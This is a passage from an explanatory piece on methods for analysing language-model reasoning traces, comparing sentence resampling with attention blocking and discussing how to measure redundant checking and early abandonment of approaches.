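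Single sentences allow more precise interventions than attempts do. Besides replacing a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to it, so that later text couldn't draw on it directly. The effects on later sentences correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), though the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces. The researchers acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model an unnatural input, which makes resampling the safer test of what a single sentence causes.

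For redundant checking, the solution is the better unit, because a check is redundant only relative to an answer the model already has. Resampling can still show whether the model had settled on that answer. In the binary-digits trace, the model first gives 19 bits at sentence 41. The tail measure from Chang and colleagues would count everything after that as redundant. But the resampled continuations don't all agree on 19 until after sentence 73, because the model keeps returning to its earlier answer of 20. At least some of those 32 sentences may have helped settle the answer.

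Studying early abandonment requires dividing traces into thoughts, since most backtracking sentences don't change the approach. Researchers could improve the test by resampling at the sentence where the model switches, then comparing the accuracy of continuations that switch with that of continuations that stay on the same approach. Both groups would share the same preceding text, and researchers wouldn't need to give the model the answer or ban words such as "wait". The comparison would fail where the model almost always switches, because too few continuations would stay. A continuation that stays might also switch a few sentences later, so researchers would still need to divide the new text into thoughts.
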